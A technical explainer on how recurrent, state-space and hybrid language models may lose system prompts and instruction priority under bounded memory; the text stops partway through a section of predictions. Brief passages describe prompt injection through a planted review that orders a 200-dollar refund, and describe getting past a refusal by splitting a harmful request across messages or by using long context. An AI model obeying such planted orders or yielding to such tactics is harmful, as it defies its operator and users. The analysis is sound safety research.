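# Alignment in recurrent, state-space and hybrid language models: refusal, system prompts and instruction priority under bounded memory

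## How these models remember, and which behaviours are at stake

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it, called the context. A transformer, the design behind most language models today, keeps a separate record of every token it has read. A recurrent model instead keeps a fixed-size array of numbers, the recurrent state, and updates it at every token. State-space models such as Mamba are a family of recurrent models, and hybrid models combine recurrent parts with the transformer's attention mechanism.

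The difference matters for alignment, which means making models behave as their developers and users intend, because some of that behaviour depends on text the model read much earlier. A company that deploys a chatbot usually puts its rules at the start of the context. A long conversation, or a task in which the model reads files and web pages, may then add hundreds of thousands of tokens. A transformer still has the rules in memory at the end. A model with bounded memory, which does not grow with the number of tokens read, may have kept only part of them, or nothing usable. Researchers also used transformers to develop most of their methods for training and testing safe behaviour, and those methods may not work on a network built differently.

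### The growing cache of a transformer

In softmax attention, the central operation of a transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares its query with the key of every earlier token. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one (the "softmax") and uses them to compute a weighted average of the values. A token whose key closely matches the query contributes a lot, wherever it is in the context.

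The keys and values of old tokens do not change as new tokens arrive, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (Mitra, Karami and colleagues, 2025) gives the cache's size for one conversation as 2 × S × L × D × p bytes, where S is the number of tokens, L the number of layers, D the width of the stored keys or values, and p the number of bytes used to store each number. The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values.

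IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, for example, has 64 attention layers and a cache that grows by 256 KiB with every token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs. At the model's limit of 131,072 tokens, the cache for a single conversation reaches 32 GiB. The time per token also grows, because the model compares each new token with all the stored ones. On a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, Mitra and colleagues found that small, optimized transformers ran out of memory at about 65,000 tokens, while state-space models reached roughly four times that length.

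In return, the transformer keeps an exact record. The entry for the first token is unchanged after 100,000 more tokens, and the model can read it directly when processing any later token.

### The fixed-size state of a recurrent layer

A recurrent layer replaces the cache with a state. Most of the current designs fit one pair of equations:

stateₜ = Aₜ stateₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

outputₜ = Cₜ stateₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t. Aₜ determines how much of the old state survives, Bₜ determines what the layer writes into it, and Cₜ determines what the layer reads out. After the update, the layer discards the token and can no longer use anything that Aₜ and Bₜ did not preserve.

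The designs differ mainly in Aₜ. Plain linear attention is the simplest case. It drops the softmax, which makes it possible to add up the past in a single matrix S instead of storing it token by token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ

The product vₜkₜᵀ is a matrix that returns the value vₜ when multiplied by the key kₜ, if the key has length one. The state is therefore a sum of key-value pairs, and a query retrieves the value whose key it resembles. Aₜ leaves the old state unchanged, so each new pair is added to all the earlier ones, which neither fade nor get removed to make room.

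Mamba adds decay. For its second version, Mamba-2, Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, write the update as

Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + uₜBₜᵀ

where uₜ is computed from the input and aₜ is a number that shrinks the old state. The layer computes aₜ from the current token, which is why the literature calls Mamba "selective": an unimportant token can leave the state nearly untouched, and a token that opens a new subject can clear much of it.

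Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen models, decays the state as well, and it can also overwrite a particular entry. In the notation of Wan and colleagues:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The term αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ is the value that the decayed state returns for the key kₜ. The layer subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference, with strength βₜ. In the common form, Aₜ is now αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ), multiplied from the right, which fades the whole state by αₜ and also erases along the direction of the new key.

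A small case makes the contrast visible. Suppose a conversation gives a price as 3 and later corrects it to 5, and both statements happen to produce the same key. Plain linear attention then returns 8 for that key, the sum of the two. A Mamba-style layer with a decay of 0.9 returns 7.7. Gated DeltaNet at full writing strength and without decay returns 5, the corrected price, and at half strength it returns 4. (Real layers learn to use different keys for different things and to scale their outputs, so the raw sums do less damage than this suggests.)

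Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refines Gated DeltaNet by replacing the single decay factor for each state matrix with a separate factor for each dimension of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that this lets the layer preserve some features for a long time while clearing others quickly. RWKV, an open-source family of recurrent models, has developed in much the same way. Its early versions learned one decay rate per channel during training and kept it fixed, later ones made the rate depend on the token, and version 7 added a generalized form of the overwriting rule.

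In all these designs, training fixes the rule a layer uses to compute its decay and writing strength, and the incoming tokens determine the amounts. The equations give an operator's instruction no priority over other text, so a recurrent layer protects an instruction only if it has learned to do so in training.

The recurrent states are small compared with a long cache. Wan and colleagues measured 50.6 MiB of state per conversation in OLMo Hybrid 7B, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and 144 MiB in IBM's Granite 4.0 H-Small, which uses Mamba-2. A cache that grows by 64 KiB per token, typical for a mid-sized hybrid, exceeds 144 MiB after about 2,300 tokens.

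### Two hybrid layouts

Pure recurrent models are fast on long inputs but have lagged on accuracy. Mitra and colleagues compared three models of about 1.5 billion parameters on a 57,000-token prompt. The transformer, Qwen2.5, took 8.24 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 1.35 seconds for the state-space model Mamba-2 and 2.95 for the hybrid Falcon-H1. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Mamba-2 scored 36.1%, the transformer 47.1% and the hybrid 49.4%. The models also had different training data, so the accuracy gap doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence. Still, such results explain why developers who want recurrent layers in a large model nearly always keep some attention. In *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026) report that the purely recurrent language models they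 survey have under 15 billion parameters, while hybrids reach 2.8 trillion.

The common layout interleaves attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, repeats a block of seven Mamba layers and one attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, dated 15 February 2026 in Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. Batista and colleagues list 8 attention layers out of 32 in the 4-billion-parameter version, 16 out of 64 in the 27-billion one and 12 out of 48 in the 122-billion one. The three-to-one ratio has some experimental support. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) recounts that Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear project tried several ratios at equal compute and found three to one the best, with one to one close behind. That comparison measured general model quality and did not test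 whether a model retains its instructions.

In the parallel layout, each layer contains both mechanisms. Some heads (the units that work in parallel within a layer) perform attention, others update a recurrent state, and the layer combines their outputs. Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and NVIDIA's Hymba both work this way. Because every layer has both kinds of head, designers choose how much of a layer's width goes to attention rather than a ratio of attention layers to recurrent ones. To test what attention contributes, an experimenter can switch off whole attention layers in Qwen3.5 but has to switch off individual heads in Falcon-H1.

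The largest recent hybrids are interleaved. The layer counts below come from Raschka, and the last column shows how much the KV cache grows per token.

| Model | Released (2026) | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, 550B parameters) | June | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 | 12 KiB |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2.8T) | July | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | 27 KiB |
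| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | August | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 | 64 KiB |
| GLM refresh first shown as "Ox Alpha" (320B) | August | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11, sparse | 11.7 KiB |
| Extension of Ling 3.0 Flash (560B) | October | 63 Kimi Delta Attention | 9 | 10.1 KiB |
| Vision-language model on the Nemotron 3 Super backbone (NVIDIA, 120B) | October | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | 8 KiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, 2.8T) | November | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24, sparse | 33 KiB |

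NVIDIA counts feed-forward blocks as separate layers, although they process each token on its own and carry no memory. By that count, Nemotron 3 Ultra has 108 layers, and one in nine is an attention layer. For memory, the ratio that matters is four Mamba-2 layers to each attention layer.

Qwen3.8-27B and Granite 4.1 30B both have 64 layers, but only a quarter of Qwen's are attention layers, so its cache grows only a quarter as fast as Granite's. Batista and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B on four requests at once and measured 472 tokens per second over the first 16,000 tokens, against 218 over 256,000. The remaining attention layers caused the slowdown. A hybrid's recurrent layers have bounded memory, but the model as a whole does not, because its attention layers still hold the entire context.

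The attention layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, marked "sparse" in the table, store every token in a context that may exceed a million tokens. For each new token, they read at most 2,048 of the stored tokens, which a small selector picks. An early instruction therefore stays in the cache but has no effect through those layers on any step where the selector does not pick it.

By the end of 2026, hybrids make up a large share of the models with published weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context, and the company's statement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日* gives its mix of layer types as three to one. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear and by far the biggest open-weight model at its release. Alibaba's Qwen models seem likely to remain hybrids. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture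 is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, presents Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a preview of the Qwen4 design, and Raschka lists a 125-billion-parameter Qwen of the same date with 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 sparse-attention layers. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B followed in early December, and that model is probably a hybrid too.

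Other leading developers reduce the compute and memory needed for long contexts without any recurrent state. DeepSeek V4 compresses its attention cache, and Mistral's trillion-parameter model of October 2026 and Tencent's Hy4 use sparse attention throughout. MiniMax-Text-01 mixed in linear attention, but MiniMax's later M3 uses softmax attention in every layer. Most developers of closed models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do not disclose their architectures in enough detail for outsiders to know whether findings about hybrids apply to the most widely used assistants.

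Here, "hybrid" means a model with both softmax attention and a recurrent state. Batista and colleagues use the term more broadly. They also count Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss as hybrids, because most or half of their layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens (1,024 in the Gemma model they tested, 128 in gpt-oss). Those layers have a form of bounded memory but no recurrent state, because each token remains available in full until it drops out of the window. "Looped" models such as GLM-5.4, which run some of their layers twice for each token, are recurrent in a different sense, which concerns depth of computation rather than memory of the context.

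### Refusal, system prompts and the instruction hierarchy

Three behaviours are at stake.

A model refuses when it declines a request that its developer has trained it not to fulfil. For example, if a user asks for a procedure to make a nerve agent, the model declines to help. Developers train this behaviour in post-training, the stage after the model has learned to predict text, by rewarding refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. Refusing a harmless question, such as how nerve agents affect the body, is also a failure.

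System-prompt adherence means following the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places at the start of the context and intends to apply throughout the conversation. For example, a Brazilian bank tells its assistant to answer only in Portuguese and never to recommend particular shares. If a customer writes in English two hundred messages later to ask which shares to buy, the assistant should reply in Portuguese that it cannot advise on that. Such instructions are often arbitrary. Many banks would allow replies in English, and the assistant could not infer the Portuguese-only rule from the customer's message.

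The instruction hierarchy is a trained rule for settling conflicts between instructions. Instructions from the system prompt outrank those from the user, which outrank any text that arrives from tools or documents. Suppose the system prompt of a shop's assistant limits refunds to 50 dollars. A customer who insists on 200 should not get it. If the assistant looks up a product review that contains an order to pay out 200 dollars, it should treat the order as part of the review and continue with its task. Planting such text in a model's input to make it drop its instructions and follow others is called prompt injection.

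### What the weights store and what the context stores

These behaviours depend on memory in different ways. The disposition to refuse is stored in the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. A system prompt exists only in the context, so the model has to keep it in memory.

In a new, empty conversation, the model still declines to explain the nerve agent because its weights are unchanged, but the rule about Portuguese is gone because it was only in the previous context. Similarly, within one long conversation, updates to a recurrent state cannot alter the weights, so bounded memory cannot erase a trained refusal. It can, however, erase a system prompt, or degrade it until the model recovers the topic of a rule but not its terms.

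A transformer can also fail to follow its system prompt, even when it can recall the text. But the prompt's keys and values are still in the cache, and the failure comes from how much weight later tokens give them. In a purely recurrent model, the information may be missing from the state, and no later computation can recover it. A hybrid has both a cache and a recurrent state, and which of them carries the instruction is an empirical question.

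However, refusal also depends partly on the context. The model must recognize a request as harmful, and if a user spreads the request over many messages, the model's memory must still hold the early parts when the last one arrives. A long stretch of other text can also change the activations from which the model computes its answer, so that it fails to refuse even though the disposition to refuse is intact in its weights. Both problems can also affect models that aren't recurrent, but the first should be worse where memory is bounded.

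The instruction hierarchy depends on both the weights and the context. The model's weights hold the ranking of system over user over document, while the context contains the instructions and the information about who wrote each one. A state might preserve the fact that refunds are capped at 50 dollars but lose the fact that the operator set the cap. The model would then have no way to rank the cap against a conflicting instruction, even if it retained both instructions and the ranking rule.

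Where a rule is stored, not what it forbids, determines whether following it depends on memory. If an operator forbids medical dosages in the system prompt, the resulting refusals depend on memory, just as replying in Portuguese does. They would not if a developer had trained the same rule into the weights. If architecture were the only factor, a purely recurrent model should lose its operator's rules as the context grows, well before it loses its trained refusals, and a hybrid should do better to the extent that its attention layers carry those rules. This prediction follows from the update equations, but testing it requires measuring behaviour as well as recall.

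## How an early instruction can be lost from a fixed-size state

A recurrent layer can lose an operator's rule in four ways. The state may be too small for everything the model has to store in it. The rule may fade because later tokens keep shrinking what the state already holds. Later text may overwrite the rule. Finally, the conversation may run longer than the sequences the model saw in training, so the state takes on values that the rest of the network was not trained to use.

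Most of the evidence comes from tests of associative recall, in which a model reads key-value pairs, such as names and birth years, and must later return the value for a given key.

### Capacity

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proves a limit on recall for any model whose state has a fixed size. Suppose the state contains q bits and each stored value is one of V equally likely possibilities. A model that returns the right value with probability 1 − ε can then recall at most n pairs, where

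n ≤ q / ((1 − ε) log₂V − 1)

The proof compares the information the state can hold with the information the answers require. The model computes its answer from the final state and the key in the question, so a stored value can affect the answer only through the state. By the data processing inequality, the answers carry no more information about the stored values than the state does, which is at most q bits. A value with V equally likely possibilities has log₂V bits of uncertainty. By Fano's inequality, guessing it correctly with probability 1 − ε requires at least (1 − ε) log₂V − 1 bits of information about it. The values are independent, so guessing n of them requires n times as much, and that total cannot exceed q.

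With a large vocabulary and few errors, the number of values a model can recall from its state is limited to roughly the number of bits in the state divided by the number of bits per value. This limit is the same after a thousand tokens as after a million.

For example, one head with a 128 by 128 state, stored at 16 bits per number, holds at most 262,144 bits. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17.2 bits, so a 500-token system prompt needs about 8,600 bits, or 3.3% of that state. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 1.7 million bits, more than six times what the state can hold. Both estimates of the bits needed are high because real text is partly predictable. A whole model has many such states. OLMo Hybrid 7B has 50.6 MiB of state, or 424 million bits.

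Limited capacity alone therefore need not make a model lose its system prompt, because the prompt is small and the model could keep it through any amount of later text by discarding other information. But the model must have learned to do this, and it must retain the rule long before a message arrives that the rule applies to.

Trained models recall far less than the theoretical limit allows. Zhou tested small models, with two layers of width 64, and found that every fixed-state design used less than 0.1% of its capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, used much more of it with training aimed at recall. Their linear-attention layers recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. Changing the number of parameters or the arrangement of heads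 made little difference at a fixed state size. At one pair per 36 numbers, the 128 by 128 state above would recall about 455 pairs, while Zhou's formula allows well over 10,000.

Interference between pairs explains much of the shortfall. Reading a linear-attention state with the key kⱼ returns

S kⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (kᵢ·kⱼ) vᵢ

The sum is contamination from the other pairs. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) notes that it vanishes if all the other keys are perpendicular to kⱼ and is generally present otherwise. At most 128 keys with 128 dimensions can be mutually perpendicular. *Direct access attention* (2026) accordingly estimates that linear attention can hold a number of pairs proportional to the number of heads times the key dimension, 264 in its experiments, before contamination sets in. Lindqvist and Orvieto saw accuracy fall smoothly as they added pairs, which is consistent with contamination because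 a slightly contaminated readout can still be closest to the right value.

A larger state helps a model recall earlier text. In *StateX*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) enlarged the states of two already trained models with 1.3 billion parameters each. In the first, which used gated linear attention (GLA), a form of linear attention with decay, they merged all the heads of a layer into one. H heads with states of size d by d hold Hd² numbers in total, while one merged head of size Hd by Hd holds H times as many and needs no new parameters. The second model, Mamba-2, shares its keys across heads, so they lengthened the keys instead, which added less than 1% to the parameters. They changed four layers in each model, which increased the total state by about half, and trained on another 10 billion tokens. On tests that hide a fact in up to 64,000 tokens of text, average accuracy rose by 16.2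 percentage points to 42.2% for the GLA model and by 6 points to 39.2% for Mamba-2.

Studies disagree about which update rule makes the best use of a given state. In Zhou's tests, GLA recalled nine pairs, plain linear attention three and Mamba one. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) also reports that plain linear attention did badly with 16 or 24 pairs, while a gated version succeeded once its state was large enough. Lindqvist and Orvieto instead found that plain linear attention and DeltaNet (the overwriting rule without decay) did best, while the gated designs learned more slowly but gradually caught up. They trained each model for 128 passes over 100,000 examples, so some of the differences in shorter experiments may reflect how fast a design learns to recall rather than how much it can hold.

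### Decay

A layer with decay multiplies an early token's contribution to the state by a retention factor at each later token. With a factor of 0.999, 37% of the contribution remains after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. Keeping 37% after 100,000 tokens would require an average factor of about 0.99999.

Decay clears away old pairs that would otherwise interfere with new ones, but it also weakens entries that may still be needed. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) analyses this trade-off for a layer with a fixed gate. Let τ be the number of tokens after which 37% of an entry remains, and d the dimension of the memory. An entry written Δ tokens ago is retrievable while its remaining strength, e^(−Δ/τ), exceeds a threshold proportional to √(τ/d). Solving for Δ gives a maximum distance of order τ log(d/τ). The logarithm changes slowly, so this distance is roughly the decay time τ. According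 to the same analysis, the layer needs some decay to generalize at all, but decay limits retrieval to recent entries.

In real models, gates vary with the input, which can help a model preserve an early instruction. Mamba computes a step size Δₜ from each token (a different Δ from the distance above), and its retention factor is exp(−cΔₜ), where c is a positive number learned in training. The step size also scales what the layer writes to its state, so when Δₜ is close to zero, the layer preserves its state and writes almost nothing from the current token. *Sessa* (2026) calls this freezing time, and proves that if a Mamba layer cannot keep its step size near zero over a long stretch, the influence of earlier tokens shrinks exponentially with distance. Gated DeltaNet computes retention and writing strength separately, so it can write a new token at full strength while keeping retention near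 1.

Even if a model's retention factor is close to 1, an early instruction may still fade over a long conversation. A gate that retains everything on 99 of every 100 tokens and 90% on the hundredth leaves 0.003% of the original signal after 10,000 tokens, slightly less than a constant retention of 0.999 would leave. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) states that Mamba's retention can approach 1 on selected tokens but has to stay below 1 on average, because the state could otherwise grow without limit.

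Measurements of large hybrids suggest that most of their recurrent memory is short-lived. *DASC* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimated retention per token from the weights of three models. The median was 0.471 in Kimi Linear, 0.942 in Kimi K3 and 0.969 in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. At those rates, an entry falls to a thousandth of its strength after about 9, 116 and 219 tokens. The estimates assume a typical input to the gate. Their ranking of units within a layer agreed well with the decay observed on real text (median correlations of 0.80 to 0.90), but this does not confirm the absolute numbers.

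Some units retain information much longer. When Yu and colleagues dropped every unit with an estimated horizon of 512 tokens or less, about 40% of the stored state remained in Qwen3-Next, 29% in Kimi K3 and 4% in Kimi Linear. These are the largest shares of the state that could hold anything older than 512 tokens. These models also have attention layers, so training may have done little to make the recurrent layers retain information for long.

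The same division into short and long memories appears in a model without such help. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) measured how long each of 15 identical heads retained information. In some heads, an entry decayed to 37% of its original strength within one to three tokens, while in the slowest this took up to 322. If decay continued at that rate, the slowest head would retain 0.2% of an entry after 2,000 tokens.

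Finer control over decay does not guarantee longer memory. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens. Plain linear attention got 91.4% right, and Gated DeltaNet, which has one decay factor per head, got 88.0%. Kimi Delta Attention, which has a separate factor for each channel, got only 48.5% with a state of the same size. Many of its channels did not learn a retention close to 1, so they kept erasing what the layer had stored. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's ordinary language models, however, Kimi Delta Attention was the best linear design overall.

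A single factor per head is not selective, as *Linear Attention Architectures* notes, so a head that uses it to clear an abandoned topic also weakens any operator rule it holds.

### Overwriting

The delta rule, the overwriting step in DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, works cleanly if the new key is identical or perpendicular to the old one, but most pairs of keys are neither.

Suppose the state holds one pair, S = v₁k₁ᵀ, and the layer now writes v₂ under the key k₂ at full strength and without decay. Both keys have length one, and their similarity k₁·k₂ is 0.5. The layer first reads what the state returns for the new key:

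S k₂ = v₁(k₁·k₂) = 0.5 v₁

It then writes the difference between v₂ and this readout:

S′ = v₁k₁ᵀ + (v₂ − 0.5 v₁)k₂ᵀ

Reading the new state with the old key gives

S′k₁ = v₁ + 0.5 (v₂ − 0.5 v₁) = 0.75 v₁ + 0.5 v₂

Reading with the old key now returns three quarters of the old value plus half of the new one. In general, for a key similarity of c and a writing strength of β, the result is (1 − βc²)v₁ + βc v₂. In this example, plain linear attention would have returned v₁ + 0.5 v₂, which contains the same amount of the new value but keeps all of the old one. The delta rule weakens the older value but returns exactly v₂ for the new key.

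Small overlaps between keys add up. If later keys are perpendicular to each other and each has a similarity of 0.1 to k₁, fifty full-strength writes remove half of v₁ and a hundred remove all of it. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, 128 full-strength writes under mutually perpendicular keys erase everything the head held before. A model can prevent this by using a low writing strength for unimportant tokens, or by keeping their keys away from the key of a rule it must retain. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) identifies the same side effect on overlapping keys and proposes a different update, in which a stored pair is preserved if either its key or its value is perpendicular to that of the new pair.

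Deliberate corrections can also fail. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) stored an old value and then a new one under noisy copies of the same 128-dimensional key, and measured how much closer the readout was to the new value than to the old. A score of 1 means a clean replacement, and 0 means no preference. The delta rule scored 0.999 without noise, and 0.738, 0.384 and 0.128 at noise levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Plain additive writing scored zero with and without noise. The delta rule therefore favours the later value, but only weakly if the two keys differ much.

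The old value's share of the readout also depends on how many times each value is written. If a layer writes the old value r times and then the new value r times under the same key, with every write at strength β, the readout contains the old and new values in the ratio (1 − β)^r to 1. With β = 0.2, the old value has about half the weight of the new one after three writes of each, and about a tenth after ten.

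A model that combines decay with overwriting can still have to forget old information to recover newer information. *Integral DeltaNet* constructs a case with three stored answers, the first "No" and the later two "Yes". Mamba-2 can recover both later answers through decay, and DeltaNet can do so through overwriting. Gated DeltaNet has both mechanisms, but it cannot recover the two later answers without forgetting the first.

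Two proposed designs avoid the loss by keeping exact copies of some tokens. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) adds a small, fixed-size cache to a delta-rule layer and stores the tokens that caused the largest writes. Deng, Winje and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Attention Search Linear*, divide the text into chunks and train the model to send each chunk either to softmax attention or to a Gated DeltaNet state, so that chunks it will need much later stay readable in full. With either design, a system prompt is kept in full only if the selection rule picks it. An instruction that repeats what the state already predicts would cause only a small write, so the first design's cache might leave it out.

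### Running past the lengths seen in training

A recurrent model can process text of any length because it repeats the same computation at each step, but its predictions sometimes deteriorate sharply when the text is longer than those used in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) attributes this to "unexplored states". Training usually starts each text with a state of zeros and stops after a fixed number of tokens, such as 2,048, so the network learns to use only the states that arise within that range. If the state keeps changing after that point, the network has to process states unlike any that arose in training. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the numbers in the state was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048, where training had stopped.

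Training on longer texts prevented the failure, and larger models needed longer texts than smaller ones did. More training on short texts made the failure worse. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters generalized well at first, and failed only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text considered optimal for its size.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how much the early part of a text influences the prediction at the end, by comparing the model's prediction from the full text with its prediction from the recent part alone. In ordinary text, tokens thousands of positions back should make almost no difference, but they made a large difference in the failing models. The beginning of the text still affected these models and disrupted their processing of everything after it.

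The remedy is to start the model from a nonzero state on some training texts. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four ways of choosing that state and trained three Mamba-2 models for 100 extra steps each, about 0.02% of the original training.

| Starting state during the extra training | 370M parameters | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement | Failed | Failed |
| Noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement | Large improvement | Failed |
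| Final state of an unrelated text ("State Passing") | Stable to 32,000 tokens | Stable to 32,000 | Stable to 32,000 |
| Final state of the preceding chunk of the same text | Stable to 32,000 tokens | Stable to 32,000 | Stable to 32,000 |

The remedy worked better when the starting states more closely resembled real ones, which supports the hypothesis. With 500 steps, models trained on 2,000-token sequences remained stable up to 128,000 tokens.

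"Stable" here means that the model predicts the next word as well as it did on shorter texts. A model could do that while ignoring everything except the last 2,000 tokens, so it could lose a system prompt without its predictions getting visibly worse. State Passing did reduce the influence of distant tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu recognized this problem and ran tests that require early information. After fine-tuning with matched noise on texts of 2,048 tokens, the 780-million-parameter model found a five-digit passkey in texts of 256,000 tokens every time. Copying improved less. A small model trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27% of the characters correctly in sequences of 300 tokens without State Passing, and 47% with it.

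Transformers can fail in this way too. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying tests, a transformer copied perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the longest length it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens. The DeltaNet model's accuracy declined gradually, to 62% at 16,384 tokens.

### How well recurrent layers recall in practice

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) made copying a standard test and found that transformers copy better than state-space models. Researchers have since tried to find out whether this is because the state is too small or because the models have not learned to use it.

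In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison, with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The linear models were versions of Mamba-2, GLA and Gated DeltaNet without attention layers. Each model read five statements such as "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", separated by unrelated text from Wikipedia, and then had to give the first person's year. Random guessing among the five years would score 20%.

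| Unrelated tokens | Linear models, 8B | Transformers, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | 94.9–98.2% | At least 99.5% |
| 2,000 | 68.2% at best | Above 97% |
| 4,000 | 50.2% at best | 94.6% for one of the two |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the weakest linear model had already fallen to 72.5% with 500 tokens. The delta rule gave no consistent advantage. Yet the linear models matched or beat the transformers on the usual benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, so the problem does not show up in those scores.

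Allen-Zhu suggests that the linear models had not learned to retain the name-year pairs while processing other text, which a transformer does not have to learn. More training or better data might close the gap. State size cannot be the main explanation, because each layer of the 8-billion-parameter linear models has a state of about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. The texts, at 500 and 2,000 tokens, were also well within every model's trained length.

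The same models did far better when the fact stood out. On a common test that hides an artificial sentence about a "special magic number" in other text, two of the 8-billion-parameter linear models scored 100% at 8,000 tokens. Allen-Zhu argues that such a sentence gives the model a strong signal to keep it, while an ordinary birth year does not. A system prompt could resemble either the magic number or the birth year. In chat models, special tokens mark it at the start of the context, and post-training could teach a model to preserve what follows those tokens. These base models had no such training.

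A much smaller experiment in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) supports the same explanation. It used tiny recurrent models trained to recall 32 pairs almost perfectly. When only four pairs appeared at the beginning and distractors filled the space before the question, accuracy fell to chance. Accuracy was equally poor at sequence lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens and with three different update rules. Decay would have lowered accuracy as distance increased, and a capacity limit would have affected recall of 32 pairs before recall of four.

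Boesch and Wee then changed only the training. They varied the distance between the pairs and the question, so that the model also saw easy cases. One model's score rose from 2% to 100%. The result depended on luck. With varied distances, 7 of 10 training runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 10 without. For sequences of 512 tokens, lengthening the distance on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, but lengthening it only while the model kept answering correctly succeeded in all six. They report that the method also worked on converted language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. However, those models could recall only the kinds of token they had been trained to recall, and scored at chance on others.

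Ordinary text gives a model little practice at recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto counted how often a token completes a rare two-token sequence that has already appeared in the same context, which is a natural test of recall, and found that only 1.7% of tokens do. They then trained language models of about 340 million parameters and gave them a 2,048-token passage twice in a row. The transformer predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than if it had not seen the passage. After training on copying, the same DeltaNet architecture, with the same state size, reached 99.8%, but its accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

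Lindqvist and Orvieto narrowed the gap with a gentler method that had smaller drawbacks. They repeated some sentences later in the same training text and gave extra weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a long context than with a short one. They did this for the last fifth of training, without changing the state size or the number of tokens. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four linear designs, but the models became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. When they trained Kimi Delta Attention this way from the beginning, it reached 48.9%, compared with 52.1% for a transformer with standard training. Exact answers remained less reliable. On tests with a fact hidden in 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, this model scored 54.4% when asked in the usual way, up from 37.2%, and 83.8% when the prompt repeated the words that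 had preceded the fact.

That dependence on wording limits what we can learn about instructions from recall tests. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at rare words that reappeared after 512 tokens or more. When the preceding word was the same as before, the linear models gave the correct word a probability 1.7 to 2.3 times lower than the transformer did, on average. When the preceding word was different, the gap was at most a factor of 1.2. A customer's message seldom repeats the wording of the system prompt, and a rule such as replying in Portuguese has to influence every sentence without any matching cue. The disadvantage of recurrent layers on instructions could therefore be smaller than recall tests suggest, but it could also be larger, because a model has to apply the rule without being asked.

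### Predictions for a system prompt

None of these experiments tested whether a model follows a system prompt, so what follows is prediction. It applies only to purely recurrent models, because a hybrid's attention layers may hold a second copy of the prompt.

If capacity is the cause, the damage should depend on how much new information the conversation contains. A hundred thousand tokens of repetitive server logs should do less damage than the same length of dense legal text. Arbitrary details should be lost first, so an assistant might retain the fact that refunds have a limit but lose the 50-dollar figure. A larger state should reduce the damage.

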